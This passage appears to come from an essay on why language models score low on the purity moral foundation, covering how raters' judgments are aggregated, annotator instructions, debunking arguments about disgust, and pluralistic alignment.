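How the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from women or men. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority verdict for each answer reduced it by 0.158. The difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings was 0.035.

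How a developer combines raters' judgments could matter a good deal for purity. Suppose that three raters in ten mark an answer down because they find it degrading, and the other seven see nothing wrong with it. Averaging the ratings lowers the answer's score a little, but a majority vote discards the objection, both here and on every similar answer. A developer who uses majority votes could therefore hire many raters who care about purity and still train a model that doesn't reflect their concern at all.

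In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to make the raters representative. They drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' backgrounds, to match American adults on seven characteristics, including religion. Only 56 of the 145 lived in the United States. They trained Llama base models on either the panel's preferences or those of all the raters. GPT-5.2 then judged which answers better fitted 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up and voted on.

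With the largest model, the panel's version beat the version trained on all the raters 61.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Representativeness probably explains only part of that. Sana and colleagues also trained a version on all the raters but gave more weight to those more likely to be picked for a panel. The weighting was meant to produce the same demographic balance, but this version won only 52.0% of the time. The panel's larger advantage may come partly from which 145 people were drawn, or from training repeatedly on a much smaller set of comparisons. The principles also cover far more than purity, so a model could fit them better without placing more value on purity.

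### How training can exaggerate a majority view

The example answers that a model imitates at the start of post-training may matter more than the comparisons that follow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, with the groups defined by party, education or religion. They trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and measured which group each model then sided with:

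agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. Suppose 70% of the training examples reflect the first group's opinions, and after training the model gives that group's majority answer on 85 questions and the other group's on 15. Its agreement is 0.85, so training has increased the first group's share from 70% of the examples to 85% of these answers.

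All three models exaggerated the majority in this way when they answered directly on topics covered in training. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, though part of it might arise because a model gives only its most likely answer. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. On topics absent from the training examples, the models still shifted towards the majority, but less.

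This kind of exaggeration could help explain why GPT-4.1's purity score on the MFQ-2 is lower than any plausible average for the people who wrote its training text. If most of the example answers treated chastity as a private matter, training could have pushed the model further in that direction than the average view of their writers. No one outside OpenAI can check this without seeing the examples.

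Later training on preference comparisons may do little to reverse such a tendency. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions on abortion and other disputed topics through each stage of post-training. In one test, the researchers trained a small Llama model on real conversations with ChatGPT, then on two popular sets of preference judgements, one made by paid workers and the other by GPT-4. The preference training hardly changed the model's positions, whichever of three methods they used.

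Comparisons can still have an effect. Popular preference datasets may contain few pairs of answers that differ in their values, which would give a model little to learn from. When Liu and colleagues used comparisons that pitted one group's opinions against the other's, the models changed. But a balanced set of comparisons barely moved a model that already leaned strongly one way, and it took a clear majority of opposing examples to bring it back to the middle. Training the model again on balanced example answers did remove the leaning.

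A leaning can also pass to another model through material that has nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every case the smaller models picked up some of the leaning, and the effect was strongest when the original model had been trained on religious groups' opinions. A new assistant trained on an older one's answers could therefore inherit its view of purity even if none of the questions were about morality.

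### What the instructions reward

OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT raters show how a rater who cares about purity can produce ratings that don't reflect it. Raters judged whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, where harmless meant not causing "physical, psychological, or social harm to people" or damage to property, the environment or important institutions. The examples included treating others with kindness, avoiding biased language and not giving bad advice. Degradation and sacrilege do not appear in the published excerpt. These instructions were for the final evaluation. For labelling training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above everything else, which left even less room for a moral objection to a request.

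Suppose a woman asks how to tell her parents that she is moving in with her boyfriend. One answer helps her plan the conversation, and another gives the same help but adds that couples should wait until they marry. A Catholic rater in Manila may agree that couples should wait and still rank the second answer lower, because the woman did not ask for moral advice. OpenAI's rating form also had a box for answers that express a moral judgement, next to boxes for violent content and harmful advice. OpenAI does not say that raters had to mark such answers down, but the box's placement suggests that moral judgement was considered a fault.

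OpenAI had also chosen raters who agreed with its own staff. Candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments. A candidate whose religious views led to very different rankings would have been less likely to get the job. The instructions reminded raters that users live in different countries, but the examples were that "football" may not mean the American game and "the president" may not be the American one.

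Only about 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgement (roughly 365 of 33,207), as did 0.3% of the prompts for example answers. These figures are approximate because OpenAI did not label every prompt for this. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of an inherited difference between two reward models. It therefore seems unlikely that the model learned much about purity directly from a few hundred prompts, only some of which would have touched on it.

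The raters' origins therefore explain little about InstructGPT, and the instructions they received and the way they were screened probably explain more. The same may be true of newer assistants, but no one can check unless their developers publish comparable details. None of the experiments described here directly tested the effect of the instructions. A direct test would have the same raters compare the same answers twice, once under harm-based instructions and once under instructions that also mention dignity and the sacred, and then train a model on each set of comparisons.

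### Which harms developers train against

Yan and colleagues attribute the low purity scores on their picture benchmark to developers' priorities. They note that the technical reports for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 concentrate on reducing harm and bias, which correspond to care and fairness, and they suspect that developers avoid purity because it involves religion and sexuality. This explanation fits the very high care scores of many models on questionnaires. It would also fit Kirgis's finding that models from the same provider resemble one another, although those models may share training text as well as priorities.

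Developers could probably raise a model's purity score. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for answers in keeping with sanctity. The researchers trained a classifier on replies that people had labelled by moral foundation, and used its output as the reward. The average probability that an answer conformed with sanctity rose from 78% to 93%. The model's answers changed considerably, but the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final score, so the model may have learned to score well on the classifier more than to reflect sanctity.

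A purity score can also rise unintentionally, as it did when Vaugrante and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same kind of training raised the lowest foundation scores in most of the four model families studied, though Qwen3.5 kept a lower purity score. The models' scores clustered near the top of the scale, which looks more like a loss of moral distinctions than a new respect for purity.

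### Caution about sex without a belief in purity

Some safety training may make a model behave as though it valued purity. OpenAI told raters that a harmless answer should not contain unrequested sexual or violent content, and the rating form had a separate box for sexual content. A model trained on such ratings would tend to avoid explicit descriptions, much as a prudish person would. But the rule depends on what the user asked for and doesn't address whether sex is degrading.

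A researcher could separate the two motives by asking a model to write something explicit and to judge people who enjoy such writing. The table shows what three hypothetical models would do.

| Model | Writes an explicit scene on request | Says that adults who enjoy such scenes do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Values purity | No | Yes |
| Has learned only to be cautious about sexual content | No | No |
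| Neither | Yes | No |

Questionnaires record only the judgement, so a cautious model with no belief in purity would still get a low purity score. The same caution might make a model decline to answer, which could be one reason Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to more than a fifth of their purity questions.

Caution could also raise a model's ratings of the purity vignettes, many of which involve sex, corpses or bodily fluids. A model that has learned to treat graphic material as a warning sign might rate the man who has sex with a frozen chicken as very wrong without regarding the act as impure. This might partly explain why several chatbots judged purity violations almost as harshly as people did, while many models score low on questionnaires that ask about chastity and God. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by describing the same acts in clinical language. If a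 model's ratings fell sharply, it had probably been reacting to the graphic wording, since an objection to the act itself should not depend on how the act is described.

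## Whether purity intuitions are evidence about right and wrong

Finding the cause of a model's low purity score wouldn't settle whether the score needs correcting. Even if the instructions given to raters caused the low score, they may have moved the model towards a better moral view. One argument for this appeals to people's idealized moral views, the ones they would hold if they were better informed, more consistent and less biased. If people would then give purity less weight than they do now, a model that rates eating a dead pet as only slightly wrong may have learned in training the view that people would reach by reflection.

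### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four claims:

1. People's purity judgements rest largely on mistaken beliefs, inconsistency or bias.
2. Their judgements about care and fairness rest on these errors less.
3. People who got rid of the errors would therefore give purity less weight, both in itself and relative to care and fairness.
4. The models' low weight on purity matches the weight that these people would give it.

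In the early story studies by Haidt and colleagues, students at elite universities were among the most likely to treat harmless offences as matters of taste. This seems to support the idea that information reduces concern for purity. But education changes who people spend time with as well as what they know, and the students may have picked up their tolerance from classmates without learning anything that bears on whether the acts are wrong.

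People don't reliably give up purity judgements when they reflect on them. Haidt's best-known story is about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and using contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Many people call this wrong, offer reasons that the story rules out, and then stand by their verdict without one. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. A critic will call it prejudice, but the lack of a reason can't discredit only purity judgements. People also struggle to explain why pointless suffering is bad, and hardly anyone concludes that it isn't.

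Greater consistency could even increase concern for purity. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, point out that many liberals treat the natural environment as sacred and condemn pollution for reasons beyond its harm to people. Someone who thinks it wrong to bulldoze an ancient forest that nobody visits, but sees nothing wrong with eating pizza off a corpse in private, could reconcile the two intuitions by dropping the objection to the bulldozing or by extending the same respect to the corpse.

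### The case against disgust

Critics of purity usually begin with disgust, the emotion behind it. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe two leading theories of where disgust comes from. One traces it to the grimace newborns make when they reject bitter tastes, which often signal poison. The other is that it evolved to keep people away from disease. On the disease theory, an act that endangers nobody can provoke disgust by bringing something dangerous to mind. Necrophilia, for example, may be only an attraction to corpses, but it makes people think of touching a body that might be infected.

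In *Yuck!* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Kelly draws on this history to argue that feelings of disgust should carry no weight when people decide whether something is immoral. As Clark and Fessler summarize his argument, disgust has a "hair trigger" and gives many false alarms. This sensitivity helps people avoid parasites, because refusing a safe meal does little harm and eating a contaminated one can kill. But in moral judgement, a false alarm can mean condemning someone who has done nothing wrong.

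Martha Nussbaum's objection, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), is more political. She argues that people are uneasy about their own bodies, which leak and decay, and project this unease onto groups they look down on, among them Jews, women and gay men. Ideas about unclean things can easily extend to people. Under the purity rules that the anthropologist Mary Douglas described in 1966, Indian Brahmins were supposed to avoid touching impure people as well as certain foods and substances.

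This history is a good reason to distrust disgust at groups of people. It is a weaker reason to give up purity altogether, because other moral concerns have also been used to justify persecution. Mobs have attacked minorities over invented stories of poisoned wells and murdered children, which appealed to people's concern for the supposed victims.

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have made more general debunking arguments, which explain a belief in a way that removes the reason to trust it. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Singer and Greene attribute the difference to an emotional reaction to close-up violence, and they think the closeness makes no moral difference in such a case. A similar argument against purity says that an emotional reaction to possible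 germs makes certain acts feel wrong, and would do so whether or not they were wrong. Unless something else supports the judgement that they are wrong, the feeling gives no reason to believe it.

How far disgust counts as evidence depends on how much more often it follows wrong acts than permissible ones:

odds of wrongness after disgust = odds before × P(disgust | wrong) / P(disgust | permissible)

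Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an unfamiliar practice is wrong, which is odds of 0.25. If 60% of wrong acts disgust this person and only 20% of permissible ones do, the likelihood ratio is 3, so feeling disgust at the practice raises the odds to 0.75 and the probability to 43%. If the person's disgust is oversensitive and 50% of permissible acts trigger it, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability reaches only 23%. False alarms therefore weaken the evidence but don't eliminate it. Kelly's conclusion that disgust deserves no weight requires a ratio of exactly 1, or other evidence that makes the feeling redundant.

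Nobody can measure how accurately disgust identifies wrong acts without first deciding which acts are wrong. A critic who counts only harmful acts as wrong will treat any disgust at a harmless act as a false alarm, but that result follows from the critic's own assumption. A defender who counts desecration as wrong will find disgust much more accurate.

### Experiments on induced disgust

Several experiments seemed to show that disgust from an unrelated source makes people harsher judges, which would give critics a striking example of disgust misfiring. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word such as "often", and the participants then judged misdeeds more severely when the description contained that word. Other researchers seated people at a filthy desk, released a foul smell, or showed a scene from *Trainspotting* in which a man reaches into a revolting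 toilet.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 studies, 19 of them unpublished, of whether inducing disgust makes moral judgements harsher. On average it did, by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.3% of the variation in judgements. The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, a sign that researchers had published their successes more readily than their failures. After a statistical correction for this, the effect was −0.01, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.10. Foul tastes and smells had a larger effect than disgusting pictures or films. Induced disgust did not affect judgements of purity violations more than judgements of other offences, although a theory that ties purity specially to disgust predicts that it should.

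Even 0.11 is probably too high. People seated at a greasy desk may resent the experimenter, and that resentment could affect their ratings. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit.

They also found 13 studies of whether disgust makes people condemn morally neutral acts. The average effect in those studies was 0.21, but the evidence was limited. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two later experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, which found no such effect and no sign that disgust made people judge real misdeeds more severely.

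With these results, sceptics lose one of their best examples, because people don't seem to mistake a bad smell for a moral wrong very often. The results also count against Haidt's claim that a flash of feeling directly causes moral judgement, since an extra flash should then affect the judgement. But the experiments concern disgust from an unrelated source, and disgust at the act itself might still matter.

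People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 across studies with more than 72,000 participants, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in those judgements. This may be because some people react strongly to everything, rather than because disgust has a special effect on morality. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many emotions is associated with extreme judgements on many subjects.

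### Replies in defence of purity

The best-known defence of revulsion is an essay against human cloning that the physician and biochemist Leon Kass first published in 1997, after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. In the expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), he concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" but holds that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom people cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of mutilating a corpse. He thinks that explaining the horror of incest by genetic risks alone would explain it away. He therefore treats widespread revulsion as initial evidence of a wrong and places the burden of proof on those who call it superstition.

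It is hard to know which cases are crucial. People who found marriage between races repugnant could have said the same thing. Kass admits that people now accept some things that once repelled them, but says this is not always for the better, and quotes Dostoevsky's murderer Raskolnikov on how people get used to everything. This complicates the idealization argument. Disgust could fade because people have learned something or because they have grown numb, and a historical trend towards tolerance can't by itself show which.

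Kass goes on to argue that cloning might deform the child, who cannot consent to it, and that parents would expect the child to repeat the life of the person they had copied. If these reasons are good, revulsion was a useful warning. But they are largely about harm, consent and the power of parents over children, so a model that gives weight only to harm and fairness, and none to purity, could accept most of them.

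Haidt's work suggests a different reply. If moral judgement generally starts with intuition, and reasoning mostly comes afterwards to justify it, then purity is no worse off than care or fairness for starting there too. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses purity merely because it is emotional. But Haidt's account describes how people judge and doesn't show which of their intuitions are right.

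Plakias (2013), in *The Good and the Gross*, answers Nussbaum and other sceptics by arguing that disgust has a moral function. Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, presents her view as being that disgust responds to social counterparts of poisons and germs. Bad conduct can spread, and someone who finds a colleague's fraud disgusting may be less likely to copy it. Fischer doubts that the parallel with disease is so close. He suggests instead that disgust triggers an unconscious rule of thumb, which can provide evidence of wrongdoing without tracking any one property that all wrong acts share.

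Neither view gives much reason to trust purity intuitions about the stories psychologists use to measure purity. Nobody can pick up a bad habit from a man who has sex with a frozen chicken in private and never tells anyone. A rule of thumb is also least reliable in unusual cases, and psychologists design these stories to be unusual.

The hardest objection for a debunker is that care and fairness evolved too, as Haidt and Joseph's own theory holds. Natural selection would have favoured parents who protected their children whether or not suffering is bad. If an evolved origin discredits purity, it also discredits care, and a model that scores high on care and low on purity is no closer to the truth.

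Singer answers that reason can extend concern for others far beyond the family and friends people evolved to protect, so impartial concern for welfare doesn't depend on the evolved feeling. A critic of purity can add that someone who suffers has a complaint, while a harmless private act gives nobody one. This is a real difference between care and purity, but it discredits purity only if every wrong must have a victim, which people who believe in purity deny.

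Intuitions about care also mislead people. People will often give more to save one child with a name and a photograph than to save many anonymous children. The usual response is to correct the feeling, and few people propose giving up on care. Defenders of purity can ask others to treat it the same way, by rejecting the contempt for outcasts and keeping the respect for the dead.

### If purity is about harm

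Gray and colleagues doubt that purity is a distinct moral concern, which both sides have so far assumed. They reviewed 158 papers that defined purity and found about nine different meanings, from avoiding germs to obeying God. Roughly three-quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm, explicitly or implicitly. They argue that purity has become a name for whatever people condemn that has no obvious victim.

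Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The theory of dyadic morality* that people judge an act immoral when they see an agent damaging someone vulnerable, and that they intuitively see harm in every act they judge wrong. The Brahmins whom Shweder interviewed, for example, believed that a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death could keep the father's soul from the afterlife. In one experiment, participants who had just read about someone rubbing faeces on a Bible saw more suffering in a child's face. In another, which Landy and Goodwin describe, participants had to choose between incest and allowing a serious harm. Their beliefs about which choice would cause less harm predicted their verdicts better than their feelings of disgust and sympathy did.

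When participants rated the same acts for harmfulness and impurity, the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.89, and they rated the harmful acts as more impure than the supposedly impure ones. That fits the harm theory, but people may also have been using both words to mean "bad". The ratings also don't show whether the perception of harm came first, since someone who has already condemned an act may then look for a victim.

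Against this view, Rottman and Young (2019) found that the amount of harm strongly affects how wrong a harmful act seems, while purity judgements depend much less on how often or how much someone offends. For example, starving many goats seems clearly worse than starving one, but having sex with many goats seems only a little worse than having sex with one. If people condemned the sex only for its harm, more of it should seem clearly worse. Gray and colleagues reply that such an act is so rare that doing it once reveals a bad character. Rottman and Young did not match the harmful and impure acts for oddness, because they consider oddness part of what makes an act impure.

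Oddness could also explain some of the differences between models and people. Participants who struggle to say why sex with a dead chicken is wrong find it easier to say why they distrust the man who does it, and people expect those who commit purity violations to commit harmful acts later. That expectation may be sensible when judging a stranger, but it is a poor reason to call the act itself immoral, and people who knew the man was harmless would presumably abandon it.

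If the harm theory is right, a model may differ from people in what it believes and not in what it values. Let h be how much harm someone sees in an act, from 0 to 1, and w the weight that person gives to harm:

wrongness = w · h

If a model and a Brahmin both give harm a weight of 3, they can still rate the son's meal differently. A model that estimates the harm at 0.1 would rate the meal 0.3 on the vignettes' scale from 0 to 4, while a Brahmin who estimates it at 0.9 would rate it 2.7. The difference comes from their assumptions about what happens to the father's soul. A researcher could test for this by asking the model to suppose that the meal traps the soul and checking whether its rating rises to the Brahmin's.

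In a commentary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), critics of the harm theory object that calling impurity "soul-harm" doesn't explain why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places. But treating impurity as harm matters a great deal for the idealization argument, because it turns part of a dispute about values into a dispute about facts. Medical evidence can correct a false belief that an act spreads disease, but no experiment can settle whether the dead suffer from pollution. If they do, better-informed people would care more about purity, so assuming that idealized people would be secular already decides part of the question.

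### If purity is about self-control

Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022), in *Moral disciplining*, offer another explanation for part of purity. They set aside contamination, such as eating off a corpse, and focus on what they call puritanical morality. This morality condemns lust, gluttony, drink, gambling, immodest dress and some music and dancing, and praises self-discipline and piety. Medieval Christians, for instance, considered it gluttony to eat too eagerly or crave food that was too tasty, even when there was plenty for everyone.

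Such rules are puzzling if morality evolved to help people cooperate, since overeating, for example, doesn't cheat anyone. Fitouchi and colleagues argue that cooperation takes self-control, because people must resist the temptation to steal, cheat on a spouse or leave the work to others. In their view, people condemn private indulgence because they believe it weakens self-control, and value fasting and regular prayer because they believe these strengthen it. This would also explain why the rules tend to appear together in many religions. In studies with more than 6,000 people in India, the United States, Australia and England, participants who read about someone breaking a norm of hard work tended to misremember that person as also having broken a sexual norm, and vice versa.

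Fitouchi and Nettle (2025), in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, tested the idea in five experiments with more than 3,000 people. In all of them, participants who thought that indulgence reduces self-control and cooperativeness were more likely to condemn harmless pleasures. This is only an association, so it could also be that people think drinkers are unreliable because they disapprove of them.

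On this account, too, a low purity score could reflect a belief about facts. A model that finds nothing wrong with masturbation or overeating may not believe that they make people worse neighbours. Evidence could help settle whether they do, and the answer might well differ from one pleasure to another. Better-informed people might stop condemning dancing but still worry about gambling, because compulsive gamblers sometimes steal from their families.

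Visible self-discipline may be a useful sign of whom to trust where people have no courts or insurance and must rely on their neighbours' promises. Fitouchi and colleagues use their theory to explain why puritanical rules have declined in WEIRD societies. If the rules declined because people there no longer needed them, the decline isn't evidence that anyone found them mistaken, and it would be wrong to call it moral progress that other societies have yet to make.

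### Disgust, reverence and self-discipline

The arguments against purity are strongest when applied to one part of it, disgust at odd private acts. The disgust may come from a response that helps people avoid disease, the oddness of the acts may account for much of the condemnation, and there is no victim or lasting effect to justify it. Better-informed and more consistent people would plausibly be more lenient about these acts, though Kass would still object.

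Reverence for the sacred is harder to debunk. A visitor who takes off her shoes before entering a shrine, or a family that refuses to sell a grandfather's skull, need not be disgusted by the alternative. Gray and colleagues cite research finding that concerns about divinity did not involve the queasiness that goes with avoiding germs. An evolutionary account of disgust therefore does little to undermine reverence. Whether reverence is justified depends on whether God exists and on whether things such as graves and forests can deserve respect apart from anyone's welfare, and philosophers disagree about both.

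The case for self-discipline depends partly on psychological evidence about what indulgence does to people. Many traditions also value self-discipline as part of a good life, whatever its effects on others. People might still hold that ideal after informed reflection, even if every claim about the effects of gluttony and cheating turned out to be false.

A single purity score hides these differences. A moderate American might rate all six MFQ-30 purity items at the group's average of 2.1. After long reflection, this person might lower the ratings for the two disgust items and the unnatural-acts item to zero, and leave those for God, chastity and decency unchanged. The average would fall to 1.05, close to GPT-4.1's 0.98. A model that rejected the items on God, chastity and decency but condemned harmless acts as disgusting could get the same score, though its answers would express nearly the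 opposite of the person's revised view.

### Why a matching score is not enough

As far as published accounts show, nobody produced the models' purity scores by informing people, removing inconsistencies in their beliefs and recording what they then believed. Neither the training text nor post-training reliably screens out error. A model could still, by chance, give purity the same weight that informed, consistent people would, but the match would not be evidence that the weight is correct.

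The models' purity scores are also too far apart for idealization to explain them in general. If informed and consistent people would settle on one weight for purity, most of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested weight it differently. If such people would settle on several weights, the argument is no longer a reason to prefer a low one.

The average model in that set differed from moderate Americans mainly in scoring higher on care and fairness. Lower purity scores accounted for only a small part of the difference, and the case against disgust could justify at most that part. Anyone defending the whole profile also needs to argue that idealized people would rate care and fairness as highly as the models do, and nothing about the evolution of disgust supports that claim.

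Independent support would have to come from studies of people. Researchers could ask participants of many religions and none to judge purity cases, give them accurate information about each act's health risks and social effects, let them hear the best arguments on both sides, and ask again some months later. Participants might feel less disgust at harmless acts but keep their respect for the dead. If a model's judgments matched these later ones case by case, even when researchers reworded the questions, that would be much better evidence that the model represents an idealized view than a low purity score alone.

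## Whether models owe weight to purity values people hold

A hospital serves halal and kosher meals because some patients care about what they eat, and because it has to look after people who disagree about God. It does this without taking a position on whether God cares what patients eat. Someone could likewise think purity intuitions are poor evidence about right and wrong, perhaps because people so often feel disgust at things that aren't wrong, and still want language models to take those intuitions seriously. What a model owes to users who disagree with one another is a question of fairness that would stay open even if philosophers settled whether purity matters.

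A model can give weight to a user's purity values when it helps that user, as the hospital does. It can also give purity more weight in its own moral judgments of people's conduct in general. The arguments for correction are much stronger in the first case.

### The case for correction

A doctor or an aunt brings her own moral outlook to the advice she gives, but the person asking can try somebody else. A few companies' models now advise people in many countries, and a slant in one model reaches all its users at once. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) add in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the usual training on human preferences fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They also point out that many modern societies value living with competing outlooks for its own sake.

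Some evidence suggests that models understate moral differences between countries. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The judgements varied with the language but did not preserve the differences between nations, and they matched people best in WEIRD countries. Judgements on personal and bioethical matters, the group closest to purity, clustered around values typical of those countries, while attitudes to political violence became more spread out.

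Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-2 to six open models, 50 times for each of 19 national personas, and concluded that models homogenize moral diversity. This conclusion fits some of the models better than others. With Mistral 7B, the persona made no statistically significant difference to 34 of the 36 items. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it made a significant difference to all but two, and this model also came closest to the human data. A significant difference shows that the answers varied by persona, but not that they were accurate for any of them.

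Uniform answers from models don't necessarily make people's values more alike. It is reasonable to worry that they might, since Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated advice from models influenced users' judgements. But neither Vicario and colleagues nor Münker followed users, and it would take a long study to find out whether people in Lagos who consult an assistant every day come to care less about chastity.

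Believers also have a claim to be understood. Suppose a Hindu widower asks whether he may go to his niece's wedding in the second week after his wife's death. Based only on his wellbeing, a model might advise him to go if it would cheer him up. But he may be asking whether his presence would bring ritual impurity to the ceremony, and a useful answer would address that concern and suggest that he ask the family's priest. Giving that answer requires knowledge of the custom and attention to his question, but not agreement with the belief.

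### Purity norms aimed at other people

Some purity norms constrain only the person who holds them. A woman who chooses not to cook while menstruating follows her own rule, but a mother-in-law who bars her daughter-in-law from the kitchen imposes it on someone else. If a model gave both women's views the same weight, it would favor the mother-in-law whenever enough people agreed with her.

Suppose a man wants to marry outside his caste. The marriage is worth 5 points to him, but nine relatives find it mildly polluting, and each one's disgust subtracts 1 point. The total is 5 − 9 = −4, so the relatives' mild disgust outweighs his interest in his own marriage. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called wishes about how others should fare "external preferences". He argued that counting them is a kind of double counting, because it gives people a say over other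 people's lives as well as their own.

A believer can reply that this assumes the point in dispute. It relies on the ethic of autonomy, which keeps each person's life separate from the family's and which Shweder's group thought unusual worldwide, while the relatives may believe that the marriage pollutes the whole household. But the man is, or could be, a user too, and he has far more to lose if an assistant helps his family stop him than they do if it refuses. The same protection covers a woman who wears a headscarf against the wishes of relatives who find it backward.

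The boundary is less clear when people share a space. A visitor who keeps her shoes on in a shrine affects everyone who worships there, and a housemate who fries bacon in a kosher pan makes it unusable for those who keep kosher. Rights alone don't settle such cases, and a model that dismissed the objections because nobody had been hurt would give bad advice.

### An average is not a moral standard

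Kirgis ends the vignette study by asking whether developers should aim for perfect agreement with a human baseline, adjusted to the user's politics and culture. Agreement alone can't be the goal, because majorities can be wrong. Most Americans in the 1950s disapproved of interracial marriage, and a model that matched their views would have disapproved too.

An average may not match anyone's view. If half of a population rates chastity at 1 and the other half at 5, the average is 3, and a model that answers 3 matches nobody's rating. Raising every model's purity score to a world average would also add little diversity, since it would replace one uniform outlook with another.

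### The target depends on the population

A developer who still wanted a model to match people would have to choose which people to match. GPT-4o mini averaged 3.35 on purity in Aksoy's English runs of the MFQ-2. The 19-nation survey behind the questionnaire also used English in Ireland, South Africa and Nigeria, so translation can't explain the differences in the table. The last column subtracts purity from the average of care and equality.

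| Respondent | Purity | GPT-4o mini's purity score compared with this group | Care and equality minus purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.51 | 0.84 higher | 0.97 |
| South Africa | 3.40 | 0.05 lower | 0.21 |
| Nigeria | 3.80 | 0.45 lower | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.35 | – | 0.50 |

The same model overweights purity by Irish standards, underweights it by Nigerian standards and matches South Africans almost exactly. With about 205 people in each national sample, a difference of 0.05 is well within sampling error. The relative gap is narrower in the model than in Ireland but wider than in South Africa or Nigeria, so compared with South Africans, the model underweights purity in relative terms but barely, if at all, in absolute terms.

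The choice of comparison nation matters less for some models. GPT-4.1's purity score of about 2.1 would be atypical in any of the 19 nations, which makes it hard to defend as neutral, though it doesn't prove the score wrong.

A company could instead base the model's default on the values of its own users, the citizens of the country where it sells the model, or all of humanity. If it counted users, the default would depend on where the company does business and would shift when it entered or left a market such as Indonesia. Counting all of humanity would give the Irish very little say over the advice they get in Ireland. A default halfway between Ireland and Nigeria wouldn't work well either, because it would be about 0.65 points off in both countries.

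Matching a model to a national average has a similar problem on a smaller scale. South Africans' purity scores have a standard deviation of 0.94. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten South Africans are more than a point from the average, and a model that matched it would suit them badly.

### Showing a range, adapting and matching

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to handle disagreement. They call them Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

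An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public treats as acceptable. For a question x, the window is

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add other limits, such as safety. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and a poor decision can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

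A steerable model takes a perspective along with the question and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that perspective. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a model can respond to a perspective without representing it faithfully. An assistant that quoted scripture to every Catholic user would be responding to their perspective, but many Catholics would not recognize their own views in its answers.

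A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, P_H is the share of people who give it, and g is the population. The human share is estimated from a survey, so the target is uncertain.

Three kinds of model would respond differently when asked whether an unmarried couple may live together. A model that shows a range would set out the religious and secular positions with their reasons. A steerable model, told that the user is an observant Catholic, would answer from within Catholic teaching. A distributional model would object in 40% of conversations if 40% of the population objects. Answering this way would suit a simulated opinion poll but would be absurd for an adviser, so the kind of correction has to fit the model's use.

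### Personal advice

People who ask for advice about their own lives mostly need a model that adapts to them. An engaged woman who asks whether to go on holiday with her fiancé, and mentions that she wants to follow her mosque's teaching on modesty, has already said what matters to her. The model can suggest separate rooms or a trip with her sister without deciding whether modesty is a virtue. Raising the model's default purity score would hardly help her. The new default would still be too low for many devout users, and it would make the model moralize to secular users who had not asked.

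Steering by a label such as "Muslim" would serve her less well because broad attributes can obscure the differences among people, as Sorensen and colleagues warn. When a user gives no sign of what she believes, the model can ask, or it can present a range of considerations that includes both purity and practical ones.

Adapting can also go too far. A man who writes that he grew up believing in chastity and is no longer sure needs to hear more than one side, and a model that answered only from within his parents' religion would be deciding the matter for him. The limit from the caste marriage case also applies when a father asks how to stop his adult daughter from seeing a boyfriend. A model can take his distress seriously and help him talk to her, but his values don't entitle him to the model's help in reading her messages.

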